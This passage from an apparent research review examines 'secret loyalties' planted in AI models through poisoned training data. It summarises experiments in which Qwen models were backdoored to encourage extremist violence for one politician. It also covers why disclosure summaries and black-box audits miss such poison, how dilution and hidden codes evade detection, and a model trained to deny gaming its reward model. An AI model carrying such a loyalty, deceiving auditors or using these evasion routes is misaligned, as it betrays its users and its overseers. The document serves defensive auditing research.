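| Part of the form | What the company enters | Effect of the 250 examples |
|---|---|---|
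| Provider and model | Names, release date, any earlier model it built on | None |
| Size and content | A size band, content types, languages, month of latest collection | None, unless the insider added them after that month |
| Public datasets | Names of those above 3% of public data of their type, general description of the rest | None, because 250 examples are far below 3% |
| Licensed data | Whether it has any, and of what type | None |
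| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description | None |
| Scraped websites | Crawlers, dates, top 10% of domain names | Possibly one more domain name |
| User data | Whether it used any, and from which products | None |
| Synthetic data | Models that wrote it | Possibly one more model |
| Other sources | Narrative description | None |
| Processing | Copyright and illegal-content measures | None |

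The possible changes to the summary would hardly alarm a reader. A later month for data collection is unremarkable. If the examples all came from one website, that site might contribute enough text to be listed in the top 10%, but the list could be very long. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), no developer had named the specific sites it crawled by the time enforcement began. If the insider wrote the examples with a model that the company had not otherwise used, the model's name should appear under synthetic data, but readers would not learn what it wrote. To report any of this, colleagues would also have to know where the examples came from, which the insider has a strong reason to hide.

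The Californian disclosure would give the same size range for the dataset with or without the poisoned examples. It might show an unfamiliar owner or date of first use if the 250 examples formed a separate dataset, but not if the insider mixed them into an existing one.

Much more poisoned data would be just as hard to detect from the summary, because a summary groups examples by source and shows almost nothing about what they teach a model. Lamerton and Roger used about 60,000 conversations to implant a secret loyalty. Mixed into a million clean examples, these would make up nearly 6% of the total, and the company could still truthfully leave every entry in its summary unchanged.

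### Whom the summaries are for

The lack of detail is partly deliberate. The Commission designed its form mainly to help people enforce their rights, starting with copyright and data protection. It also hopes the form will help researchers study the risks of training data, help companies that build on a model judge how diverse its data is, and make markets more competitive. AB 2013 was meant to help Californians make informed choices about AI products, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

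The European form is most detailed where it serves these aims. A newspaper needs to know whether a developer scraped its website, whereas a publisher that has signed a licence already knows about the deal. Developers therefore disclose most about the public web and least about private data and commissioned examples, which an insider could alter more easily than the public web. An auditor looking for a loyalty would also want to know "the precise manner in which providers curate the data", but the Commission chose to protect that information as commercially sensitive.

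Another weakness is that the developer writes the summary. An honest developer will omit poisoned data it has not noticed. If the chief executive ordered the loyalty, the people who write the summary may report to the person responsible. The AI Office could fine the company for a false summary, but checking whether the form was completed properly is unlikely to reveal that the summary is false.

### What summaries are good for

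A summary can still help an investigator who has evidence from elsewhere, because it commits the developer to a public account. Johnston gives an example in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* Anthropic's Californian disclosure attributed its data to web scraping and commercial arrangements with third parties. But in 2024 the company had hired someone to obtain "all the books in the world" for scanning, and litigation later exposed its downloads of pirated books. Johnston concludes that the disclosure left out at least one major source. A whistleblower who knew of a batch of fine-tuning data could similarly check whether the developer's summary had left it out.

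Two summaries from the same company can also conflict. OpenAI told Californians that it began collecting data in about 2018, but its European summary dates its crawled data from about March 2013. The difference may have an innocent explanation, such as older material that someone else had gathered, but a regulator could ask OpenAI to explain it.

Comparisons like these work only if the company's statements are definite. No discovery could contradict Anthropic's statement that its data "may include" aggregate consumer information to the extent that its sources contain it. A whistleblower who revealed a secret batch of conversations written by OpenAI's staff or vendors would not contradict OpenAI's European summary either, since it says that they create data for a wide variety of tasks. Johnston suggests that preparing a disclosure could also make a company investigate its own data and leave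 a paper trail, which would be useful to an auditor even if the published version were vague. But Johnston doubts that Anthropic's disclosure, which an AI detector classified as entirely machine-written, involved much investigation.

Summaries could also name outside suppliers, and an investigator could then ask those suppliers for their own copies of what they delivered. So far this benefit is mostly theoretical, because European rules let developers keep the names of little-known suppliers private. California's law calls for sources or owners, but the large companies have mostly given broad categories.

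The names of models may be more useful. If an auditor found a secret loyalty in GPT-5.5, OpenAI's summary would show that GPT-6 Astra had trained on text from the affected model and might have inherited the loyalty. The form's question about earlier models would also help trace products that other companies had built on a compromised model. However, developers can describe, rather than name, models that never reach the market, including the internal research systems central to Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's scenario.

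### Would more detail help?

Developers could publish exact counts for each source. If suppliers' records showed 999,750 delivered examples and the developer had trained on a million, someone would have to explain the other 250. Comparing these counts could catch added examples, but not existing ones that an insider had rewritten. It would require careful records of filtering and duplication, since these routinely change the size of a dataset and could easily hide a discrepancy of 250.

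Another option is to list the people and organisations that appear unusually often. If a small company appears in 50 clean examples and all 250 poisoned ones, its count rises to 300, six times what it would otherwise be. For a head of government who already appears in 10,000 examples, the same 250 would add only 2.5%, which would be easy to miss. The method should therefore work best for obscure principals, including insiders who want a model loyal to themselves. Banerjee's wider list of plausible principals has at most about 2,000 names, few enough to count the mentions of each. But a reader would need to know how often each name normally appears, and poisoned examples that never mention the principal would not affect the count.

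Nobody appears to have published a test of either idea on a dataset with a planted loyalty. Blankvoort and colleagues developed 242 measures of a summary's quality, but these assess whether it is clear, complete and useful to people enforcing their rights, not whether it would expose tampering. The closest experiments gave an auditing agent machine-written summaries of a dataset, but producing those summaries required access to the examples. Counting names also requires access to the data, which an outsider would need to be given. If the developer does the counting instead, a disloyal executive can change the results.

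## What happened when researchers audited models built to be secretly loyal?

An auditor without a published summary can still question the finished model or ask to search its training data. Lamerton and Roger tried both on the same set of loyal models. Questioning mostly failed, even when the auditor had strong hints, but a quick search of the data found poisoned examples. That search was easier than the one a real auditor would face.

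Researchers call an AI model with a planted flaw a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. Because the researchers know what the flaw is, they can check whether a detection method finds it.

### How the loyal models behaved

Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an openly available model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. They trained each one to encourage extremists who wanted to help one politician, even to the point of sabotage or terrorism, and to behave like an ordinary assistant otherwise.

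In one test, a user asked the 7-billion-parameter model how to deal "permanently" with the politician's enemies. The model praised the user's resolve and set out steps for targeting them. When another user felt helpless about the politician's situation but showed no sign of extremism, the model suggested joining an advocacy group. It refused to help a third user, who wanted to do something extreme for a different politician.

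Three measures describe how well the training worked. The activation rate is the share of suitable conversations in which the loyal behaviour appeared at least once. It was 70.0% for the smallest and largest models and 69.5% for the middle one, in 200 conversations each. Activation selectivity is the share of conversations with non-extremist users in which the model correctly withheld the behaviour, and it ranged from 97.5% to 98.5%. Principal selectivity is the equivalent share for extremists who supported someone else, and it was 99% or 100%. At worst, a model misfired in five of 200 conversations that superficially resembled suitable ones.

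The test conversations came from an AI model that had not written any of the training examples, so the loyal models could not succeed just by recognising a familiar style. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the results and agreed with human labels on 45 of 50 conversations. In the other five, it reported loyalty where the humans found none, so the true activation rates are probably slightly lower than the reported ones.

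On everyday conversations, the loyal models' word predictions were almost identical to those of the original Qwen models, so an auditor comparing the two there would have noticed little difference.

Lamerton and Roger also trained a 7-billion-parameter model without examples of when not to activate. It activated more often, in 77% of suitable conversations, but much less selectively. It also activated in 39% of conversations with extremists who opposed the politician, so it seems to have learned to respond to extremism about this person, whichever side the user was on. It activated for some other politicians too, mostly ones who resembled the principal politically. Auditors who did not know the principal still failed to detect the loyalty with any of their fixed questions.

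### Asking the models about their loyalty

The audits covered five levels of auditor knowledge. At the first, the auditor knows only that models can have hidden objectives. At the fifth, the auditor knows whom the model favours and when, and only has to confirm it. Lamerton and Roger treat the fifth level as a ceiling for comparison, since a real auditor would hardly ever know so much.

At each level they tried five techniques with fixed prompts:

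- In direct interrogation, the auditor simply asks the model about its loyalty.
- In an assistant prefill attack, the auditor writes the opening of the model's answer, such as a half-finished confession, and the model continues it.
- A scratchpad prefill attack does the same with what looks like the model's private notes.
- In base-model generation, the auditor removes the chat format and has the model continue a piece of text about an assistant with a secret loyalty.
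- With model-completed user turns, the auditor writes the first message and the model then writes both sides of the conversation, in effect interrogating itself.

Each technique used ten prompts, and the researchers collected three responses to each. That made 150 responses per model at every level.

| Level | What the auditor knows | 1.5B model | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
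| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | The activation condition, but not the principal | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | The principal, but not the activation condition | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

The percentages are detection rates across all five techniques. At the first three levels, none of the three models' 1,350 responses led to a detection. At the fourth level, where the auditor knew the principal, individual techniques succeeded between 0% and 17% of the time. Direct interrogation did best on the 7-billion-parameter model, succeeding in five of 30 attempts, while scratchpad prefills never worked. At the fifth level, direct interrogation of the largest model succeeded in ten of 30 attempts.

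Knowing the activation condition did not help, which may be because the fixed prompts mostly asked the models to talk about a loyalty and did not put them in a situation where they would act on it. The training conversations showed the behaviour itself. A model can learn to act in a certain way without learning to describe what it does, so these models may have learned little about the loyalty that they could report.

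The scoring was also strict. A response counted only if it correctly identified the politician, the activation condition and the behaviour. A model that named the politician but made up the condition scored zero, although a real auditor might find that partial answer very useful. The zeros may therefore understate what questioning could reveal.

However, the scorers knew the models' real objectives. Models under pressure often make up hidden objectives, and the AI judge sometimes mistook these for the real one, even though it had a full description of it. The judge flagged 106 responses, and human reviewers upheld 71 of them. An auditor at the second level would have no description to check a confession against, and might accuse the wrong politician or dismiss a true confession as made up.

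### Automated audits with Petri

An auditor can also try to provoke the loyal behaviour. Lamerton and Roger did this with Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. One AI model plays the auditor in simulated conversations with the model under test, and a second scores the transcripts for signs of misbehaviour. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, the company passed Petri's development to an independent nonprofit, according to *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026).

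Lamerton and Roger ran 20 Petri audits of each model at each level, and of the original Qwen models for comparison. They used four of Petri's scores, including one for facilitating terrorism, and read transcripts themselves. At the first four levels, the loyal models scored about the same as the originals. At the third level, Petri's auditor was told to play an extremist but not which politician to support. A model trained to refuse extremists who support anyone but its own politician would show very little sign of its loyalty.

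The loyal models became somewhat distinguishable from the originals at the fifth level, when Petri's auditor had full information and played an angry supporter of the politician the model was loyal to. Even then, the automated scores did not consistently distinguish the loyal 7-billion-parameter model from the original, and the scores for the smallest models were too noisy to compare. Human readers saw the loyal behaviour in 40% of runs with the smallest and largest loyal models and 50% with the middle one.

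They also saw it in 14 of 20 runs (70%) with the smallest original model, which had no loyalty, compared with eight for its loyal counterpart. With so few runs the gap could be chance, but it gives no sign of a planted loyalty. The most likely explanation is that the small model was bad at refusing. At this level every simulated user wanted to help the same politician, so a model that would help anyone with anything looked loyal. Training on refusals may have made the loyal version safer with most extremists. If so, the tampering could show up as an improvement in an ordinary safety test.

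An auditor can deal with this problem by repeating the audit with other names and comparing the results. Lamerton and Roger repeated the fifth-level audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians in place of the real principal. Three of Petri's four scores were higher for the real principal. With the fixed prompts, the detection rate was 18% for the principal and between 4% and 8% for the others. At the fourth level, Petri's scores for the principal and the other politicians did not differ meaningfully. This comparison can confirm a suspicion about a particular politician, but an auditor without a suspect would have to repeat it for every plausible combination of principal and activation condition.

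### Did the loyalty hide, or did it just not work?

The narrow loyalties probably evaded black-box audits, as the paper's title says they do, partly because the loyalties themselves were weak. They activated in about 70% of the researchers' own test conversations, but less often in Petri's improvised ones, even though Petri was trying to create the right conditions. Lamerton and Roger list this as a limitation and suspect that their training produced an especially narrow behaviour. A loyalty that fails to appear when a simulated extremist asks for help may also fail to appear for a real one, which would make it less useful to whoever planted it as well as hard for an auditor to find.

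Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker with better data could close this gap. It isn't obvious whether that would help the attacker or the auditor, because a loyalty that worked in more situations would do more harm but would also give an auditor more chances to see it. Lamerton and Joe Kwon are supervising a research training project whose experiments may address this question next. According to MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, they plan to find out how broad a loyalty can be and to stress-test methods of detecting it.

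Another possibility is that Petri's conversations were not convincing enough. The activation condition that Lamerton and Roger gave to third-level auditors included evidence that the situation was real and not a researcher's probe. Simulated conversations often don't look real. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) scored how well Petri's transcripts passed for real use of a coding assistant. The average score was 4.6%, rising to 32.8% when Petri had genuine system prompts, tools and code. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) also added measures to stop models noticing that they are being tested.

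More realistic audits might therefore catch more loyalties, but nobody has shown this. Kissane and colleagues found that the extra realism did not significantly change how often models cheated on their tasks, the misbehaviour the audits were meant to detect. But those models had no planted loyalty that depended on the situation being real, so the result may not apply to models with such a loyalty.

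### Diluting the poison

In the main experiment, poisoned examples made up most of the training data, but a real attacker would have to mix them into a much larger clean dataset. Lamerton and Roger therefore trained three more 7-billion-parameter models, for which poisoned examples made up 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the training data. The clean examples came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT.

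| Poison fraction | Activation rate | Loyal behaviour in fifth-level Petri audits | Poisoned share of transcripts the data monitor rated most concerning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 0 of 20 | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3 of 20 | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 0 of 20 | 1 of 3 |

The loyalty persisted despite dilution, and the models almost never activated at the wrong time. The three activation rates are so close that their order could be due to chance. Black-box audits did even worse than before. When the auditor knew who the principal was, no fixed-prompt technique succeeded more than once in 30 attempts. Petri provoked the behaviour in only one of the three models, and only when it was given full information.

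However, the researchers lowered the fraction of poisoned examples only by adding clean data. Each model was still trained on poisoned examples about 48,000 times, which implies about 1.5 million training examples in total at the lowest fraction, counting repeats. The result fits Souly and colleagues' finding that clean data does little to protect a model if the amount of poison stays the same, but it doesn't show how few poisoned examples would be enough.

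### Searching the data

Lamerton and Roger tested a search of the data by giving 100 random transcripts from each mix to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly cheap model. They asked it to rate how concerning each transcript was as training data, from 1 to 5. In the 12.5% mix, five of the seven transcripts rated 5 were poisoned, compared with three of five in the 6.25% mix and one of three in the 3.125% mix.

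The monitor's instructions did not mention loyalties, politicians or extremism. It therefore had less information than even a first-level auditor of the finished model, who knew to look for a hidden objective. Those auditors found nothing in hundreds of responses, while the monitor found poison in each sample of 100 transcripts. This is good evidence that access to the training data can reveal a loyalty that questioning the model misses. Lamerton and Roger conclude that dataset monitoring "provides a primary line of defence".

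The samples are too small to show how good a defence it is. One correct flag out of three is compatible with a true precision of about 6% to 79%, and five out of seven with 36% to 92%. The paper also reports only precision, not the detection rate.

A random sample of 100 transcripts would include, on average, about 12 poisoned ones if drawn from the first mix, six from the second and three from the third. If the samples were typical, the monitor gave its top rating to between a third and a half of the poisoned transcripts. It also gave that rating to two clean transcripts in each sample, a false positive rate of about 2%.

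A monitor with a detection rate of 40% and a false positive rate of 2% should have a precision of about 74% in the first mix, 57% in the second and 39% in the third. The observed figures were 71%, 60% and 33%. Precision fell because poisoned transcripts became rarer while false alarms stayed constant, and the fall does not suggest that dilution made individual poisoned transcripts harder to recognise. At the same rates, only about one flag in 200 would be correct in a dataset with 250 poisoned examples in a million.

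Luck also matters when the sample is this small. With a 40% detection rate, another random sample of 100 transcripts from the most diluted mix would have a more than one in four chance of producing no correct flags. An auditor could avoid this by having the monitor read more transcripts, which is affordable with a cheap model, but people would then have to check more false alarms.

A bigger concern is that the poisoned transcripts were so blatant. They showed an assistant encouraging political violence, which would alarm anyone who read them. Lamerton and Roger therefore argue that a single flagged transcript would be enough to start an investigation, even if the other two flags were false. That argument is reasonable for this loyalty, but it would not work for one that made a model slightly favour a particular supplier, because a single favourable comparison looks like an opinion. Lamerton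 and Roger also warn that attackers may be able to craft data that evades monitoring entirely.

The clean data may also have made the task easier. AI models wrote the poisoned conversations, whereas the clean ones came from real people using ChatGPT, so the two sets must have differed in style and subject as well as in how dangerous they were. The monitor may not have used these differences, since it rated each transcript separately and its instructions did not ask about style, but the experiment can't rule out that it did.

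A developer's real fine-tuning data would also contain more examples that could mislead a monitor. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, and the examples can include conversations in which an extremist asks for help and the assistant declines. A monitor that rated those as highly suspicious would produce many more false alarms than it did on WildChat. Lamerton and Roger could have tested this, because their own training set included thousands of refusals in similar-looking conversations, but they did not report the monitor's ratings for those refusals separately.

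In their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML, Lamerton and Roger describe dataset monitoring and white-box auditing as "likely necessary complements" to black-box methods, which is more cautious than the paper's conclusion. They did not test any white-box methods.

### A hackathon with loyal models

Outsiders got a chance to try from 24 to 26 July 2026, when Apart Research, which runs short research competitions, and Formation Research, which Lamerton founded, held a weekend hackathon on secret loyalties. An announcement for one of the local sites, *Secret Loyalties Hackathon* by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, lists tracks on building loyal models, detecting loyalties, removing them, testing methods of attack, and governance.

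The organisers gave participants models to audit. One, *sl-organism-a-7b*, was a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5 that Alamerton released with almost no information. Participants had to work out whether it had a secret loyalty and, if so, what activated it and what it did. This is much closer to a real audit than a test in which the researchers already know the answer, and it corresponds to the second of Lamerton and Roger's levels.

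*A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI* describes one audit attempt, based on how security teams investigate disloyal employees. The participant first asked the model directly, and it denied having any hidden loyalty. In made-up business scenarios, it played down security flaws in software and advised against disclosing them. Finally, the participant gave it pairs of scenarios that were identical except for the company names. The model recommended strict regulatory scrutiny for one company, but made excuses for the other's market power and suggested ways to protect its reputation.

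Changing only the name is a sensible method, and Lamerton and Roger used the same idea to confirm their principal. But the account includes no counts, so the bias may have appeared in most of the pairs or just a few. It also doesn't mention a test of the original Qwen model, which might have responded differently to the two names too. The untrained model that looked loyal in 70% of Petri runs shows why this comparison is necessary. Alamerton's release does not disclose the real loyalty, so readers cannot tell whether the participant found it or an ordinary quirk of the model.

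Another entry, xero91's *Secret-loyalty model organisms (Track 1)*, released a wider range of loyal models, ten in all, with 1.5 billion parameters each. Four favoured a country, two a company, two an ideology, one a political leader and one an executive at an AI company. The two that favoured an ideology fall outside the usual definition of a secret loyalty, because an ideology is not an actor. Each model slanted its answers on a narrow topic towards its principal's position, which is closer to everyday influence than encouraging terrorism is.

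The models' activation rates ranged from 50% to 100%. None activated for the wrong principal, but some activated in the wrong circumstances. The model loyal to an AI executive activated in every test where it should have, but also in half of the tests where it should not have. The highest black-box detection rate for each model ranged from 20% to 80%, well above most of Lamerton and Roger's figures.

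These results are weak evidence that a steady slant is easier to detect than a rare and extreme behaviour. xero91's release does not give the sample sizes, but every detection rate is a multiple of 20%, so there may have been as few as five attempts per test. Each figure is also the best result for that model, and the best of several small tests tends to look high by chance. The maximum rates were 60% and 80% for the two companies' models and between 20% and 60% for the four countries' models, but there were too few models and attempts to tell much about which principals are easier to detect.

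In *LoyalLens*, a related project apparently from the same event, 2vane trained pairs of models on data that was identical except for about 120 tokens in the answers, so that one model favoured a fictional principal and the other was neutral. A simple test of their internal activity told the two apart perfectly, even on prompts that did not mention the principal. But the test needed the neutral twin for comparison, and an auditor would rarely have a copy of a suspect model that differed only in lacking the loyalty. A test trained on one principal also did not work for another.

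## Can an auditor who has the whole dataset find the poisoned part?

A team of people can't carefully read a million training conversations, so an auditor with the whole dataset has to read a sample, have an AI model do the reading, or search for something specific. Experiments suggest that seeing the data helps a lot, partly because the auditor can use it to decide what to ask the model being audited.

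### How much would the auditor have to read?

Suppose again that an insider has slipped 250 poisoned conversations into a million. A random sample of *n* examples has a 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of including at least one poisoned example, where *p* is the fraction of examples that are poisoned. Here *p* is 0.00025, so a sample of 100, the size that Lamerton and Roger gave their monitor, has only about a 2.5% chance. The auditor would need about 12,000 examples for a 95% chance. For pretraining data with 250 poisoned documents among roughly 155 million, as in Souly and colleagues' largest dataset, the auditor would need about 1.9 million documents for the same chance.

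A cheap AI model could read the whole dataset instead. At the approximate rates of Lamerton and Roger's monitor (40% detection and 2% false positives), it would flag 100 of the 250 poisoned conversations and about 20,000 clean ones, so about 0.5% of the flagged conversations would be poisoned.

Flagging still helps, because poisoned conversations are 20 times more common among the flagged ones than in the whole dataset. A person reading flagged conversations in random order would have a 95% chance of reaching a poisoned one within about 600, compared with 12,000 for someone reading the whole dataset at random. At two minutes each, that is 20 hours of reading instead of 400. If the poison is as blatant as incitement to violence, the reader can stop at the first poisoned conversation.

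If the loyalty is subtle, the reader might miss it in a poisoned conversation, so the auditor would need to reduce the number of flagged conversations and look for a pattern in those that remained. A stronger model could review the flagged conversations again. If it kept 80% of the poisoned ones and 5% of the clean ones, about 1,080 conversations would remain, and precision would rise to about 7%. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the clean conversations that the first model wrongly flagged are likely to be difficult ones, such as political arguments and violent fiction, and the second model may wrongly flag them too.

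The auditor could also group the flagged conversations by the person or organisation they favour. A head of government who appears in 10,000 clean conversations would normally get about 200 flags. The 100 flagged poisoned conversations would raise that number by half, even though the poison would hardly change how often the name appears in the dataset. For someone who appears in only 50 clean conversations, flags would rise from about one to about 101. In practice, controversial people probably trigger more false alarms, so the auditor would need to know how many flags each name normally gets.

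Grouping also depends on a reasonably good monitor, and one that recognises incitement to violence may not recognise mild favouritism. If the monitor caught only 4% of the poisoned conversations, the head of government's flag count would rise from 200 to 210, which could easily be chance.

### An agent that reads the data and questions the model

Companies such as OpenAI let customers fine-tune models on their own data, which a customer can do to remove a model's safety training. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) built an AI agent to catch such customers before they can use the fine-tuned model. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, could read the fine-tuning dataset and query both the original and the fine-tuned model. It ended each audit with a risk score from 0 to 10.

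The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI models on eight harmful datasets, all based on published attacks:

- Two taught the model to drop its refusals when it received a particular system prompt.
- Two hid harmful exchanges in a code.
- One contained insecure computer code, which can make a model misbehave in unrelated areas.
- One put the insecure code behind a trigger.
- One contained only sequences of numbers written by a misaligned model.
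- One mixed ten poisoned examples into 990 ordinary ones, a poison fraction of 1%.

They also fine-tuned five models on benign datasets. Two of the datasets contained general instructions and answers, and the others contained facts about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code presented as teaching material.

OpenAI's moderation tool, an ordinary content filter, was nearly useless. It flagged nothing in most of the harmful datasets. It flagged none of the ten poisoned examples, but it did flag about 11% of HelpSteer, the public collection that supplied the 990 ordinary examples. The flagged text included a harmless passage about death.

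The agent audited each of the 13 models 20 times with each set of tools. Besides reading individual examples and questioning the models, it could ask for a summary of the entire dataset, run a standard test of 330 harmful requests, adapt that test to a suspected attack, or write Python code. The table shows how often the agent flagged harmful models, at three false positive rates.

| Tools | 0% false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
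|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to the models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training examples | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Examples and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Examples, questions and standard test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Examples, questions and dataset summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Examples, questions and adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
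| Examples, questions, adapted test and dataset summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of the above plus Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Questioning the models without the data was hardly better than guessing. When the agent could only ask questions, a randomly chosen audit of a harmful model gave a higher score than a randomly chosen audit of a benign one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When the agent had only the training examples, the figure was 85%.

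The 56.2% figure is less reliable. There were only 100 audits of benign models for each set of tools, so a 1% false positive rate means a single false alarm. At that rate, adding Python appears to raise detection from 4.2% to 56.2%, but at a 5% rate it makes almost no difference. The larger gap probably overstates Python's benefit, since one or two benign models that happened to get very high scores could produce all of it. The advantage of seeing the data is much more reliable, because it appears at all three false positive rates.

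The data helped because the agent could learn from it how to provoke the bad behaviour. In one audit, the agent found an unusual system prompt in the training examples and ran the harmful-request test with it. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers 84% of the time, compared with 10% under an ordinary prompt. The original model gave no harmful answers under the unusual prompt. The agent also found a backdoor's trigger by reading the data and then confirmed it on the model. An auditor without the data would have had to guess the exact string.

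### Ten poisoned examples in a thousand

Of the eight datasets, the one with ten poisoned examples is the closest to an insider's attack. The agent could read only one example at a time, and its audits lasted around 20 steps. If it had spent all 20 reading random examples, it would have had about an 18% chance of seeing a poisoned one. Egler and colleagues found that this attack was indeed hard to catch by looking at individual examples.

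Audits caught the poisoning once the agent could request a summary of the whole dataset. A cheaper model, Claude 3 Haiku, read the dataset in blocks of 100 examples and copied out any that looked suspicious. Another instance then condensed the results into a report. The agent could use the copied examples to question the fine-tuned model. Having even a weak model read everything made up for the agent's tiny sample.

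It is unclear how well this would work on a million examples with 250 poisoned ones. There would be 10,000 blocks, about 250 of them containing poison. If the summariser copied out 2% of clean examples, there would be about 20,000 false alarms to condense into the report. In the experiment, the same rate would have produced about 20 false alarms alongside ten poisoned examples.

With every tool available and a 1% false positive rate, the agent caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time. It did worst on the number sequences, because nothing in their text shows what a model would learn from them. It also did worse on a code that hid messages in lines of poetry than on one that swapped letters. The backdoored dataset got some of the highest risk scores, perhaps because the training data for the agent's underlying model included text about sleeper agents.

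A single agent using only training examples and questions caught 5.6% of the harmful models. When a second agent with the same tools reviewed the results of ten audits and investigated further, it caught 49.4% with no false positives. Single agents sometimes fixated on a few examples, and a reviewer that sees ten investigations can notice when one has gone wrong. A basic audit cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning, so running ten is affordable.

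Some of the false alarms were partly justified. Harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, and the agent persuaded a model trained on ordinary instructions to list ways of destroying property. The agent gave high scores to the model trained on protein data because it mistook the data for false medical information. It could find something wrong with almost any model if it tried hard enough. Audits for loyalty have the same problem, because a determined auditor could probably pick almost anyone and find a topic on which a clean model seems to favour them.

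Egler and colleagues tried to evade their own agent by planting distracting documents in the data, but failed. They warn that a sophisticated attacker might still succeed, perhaps with better-hidden messages, triggers that depend on meaning, or examples addressed to the agent itself. Detection also depended on the auditing model. With training examples and questions, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6% of harmful models at a 1% false positive rate, and Claude Sonnet 4 caught 20.3%.

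None of the eight models was loyal to anyone. The agent was looking for models that would help with harmful requests, and it had a ready-made test for that. An auditor looking for a loyalty would have to write a test for each suspected principal. The agent also knew that the original model was safe, but an auditor of a company's newest model may have no trustworthy earlier version to compare it with. An auditor could still look for a loyalty in the same way, by reading the data, forming a suspicion, and trying to confirm it on the model.

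### The 2025 auditing game

Human auditors have also done better with access to the training data. In 2025, Marks and colleagues organised an auditing game in which one team trained a model with a hidden objective and four other teams tried to work out what it was. Three succeeded. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

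The hidden objective was to earn high scores from a reward model, a program that scores a chatbot's answers during training. Reward models have biases, and a chatbot can score well by exploiting them instead of being helpful. According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), the researchers invented about 50 biases, such as favouring recipes that include chocolate and answers that recommend films, and trained the model on documents describing them. They then trained it to exploit most of the biases and to deny doing so. In the replication, the model also exploited biases that it had read about but had not been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned the general aim and not just a list of habits.

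One team's failure is weak evidence, since that team may have been unlucky or less skilled. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* provides more evidence because Anthropic had AI agents play the game many times. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and a system that pooled many agents' findings did so in 42%. The most useful tools were those that searched the training data by meaning and those that examined the model's internal activity. Anthropic developed the agents on this same game, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

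The training data was unusually informative because some of the documents explained the biases outright, so an auditor who found those documents could read a description of the flaw. A company that implanted a loyalty through example conversations would leave no such explanation, and the auditor would have to infer the purpose from seeing the model favour someone.

The objective also differs from a loyalty because it serves nobody. The model exploited the scoring system for its own sake, so the auditors could not ask who benefited. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that because the biases were invented, outside reviewers could not identify them from the model's answers alone. They might notice frequent mentions of chocolate but have no reason to connect them to a reward model. An auditor investigating a loyalty has a better starting point because the number of plausible principals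 is limited.

On the other hand, the game's model showed its odd habits in ordinary conversations about recipes or countries, so the auditors had plenty of symptoms to investigate and needed the data to explain them. A narrow loyalty might appear in almost no ordinary conversations, and an auditor might need the data to find any symptoms at all.

### Searching for names and meanings

The simplest way to search a dataset is by keyword. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares several versions. Jaccard similarity divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. TF-IDF gives more weight to rare words, because two texts that share an unusual surname are more likely to be related than two that share "the". BM25, a standard method in search engines, also adjusts for the length of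 the text.

A keyword search for the right principal can greatly reduce the number of conversations to check. If the principal appears in 50 clean conversations and all 250 poisoned ones, the search returns 300 conversations, five in six of them poisoned. If the principal is a head of government who appears in 10,000 clean conversations, the search returns 10,250, of which 2.4% are poisoned, still about 100 times the fraction in the whole dataset. An AI monitor that read only those 10,250 conversations would produce about 200 false alarms instead of 20,000.

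The auditor needs the right name but could search for everyone on a list of suspects. Searching is easy for Banerjee's 25 high-priority principals and probably manageable for the longer list of 2,000. It would miss conversations that referred to the principal only by a nickname, an office or a policy.

Searching by meaning can catch some of those. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The auditor describes what to look for, and the program returns the texts whose lists are closest to the description's. A search for "praise for the minister's plan" might find a conversation that uses none of those words. An auditor who has already found one poisoned conversation can use it as the query to look for others like it.

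Meaning-based search is still unreliable when the connection is indirect. *DataDignity* (2026) tested methods for finding the document behind a model's answer. One of the better embedding searches ranked the right document first only 8.5% of the time for straightforward questions and 1.1% for indirect ones. A scoring model trained for the task did so 56.2% and 9.2% of the time. An auditor would need to find only one of the 250 poisoned conversations, and any of them would do. But if the loyalty shows up as selective omissions or slightly unfair comparisons, there may be no obvious phrase or topic to search for.

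### Looking for examples that don't fit

An auditor who doesn't suspect anyone in particular of planting the loyalty could look for statistically unusual examples. A program measures features of every example, such as its length, its embedding or how badly the model predicts it, and flags the outliers.

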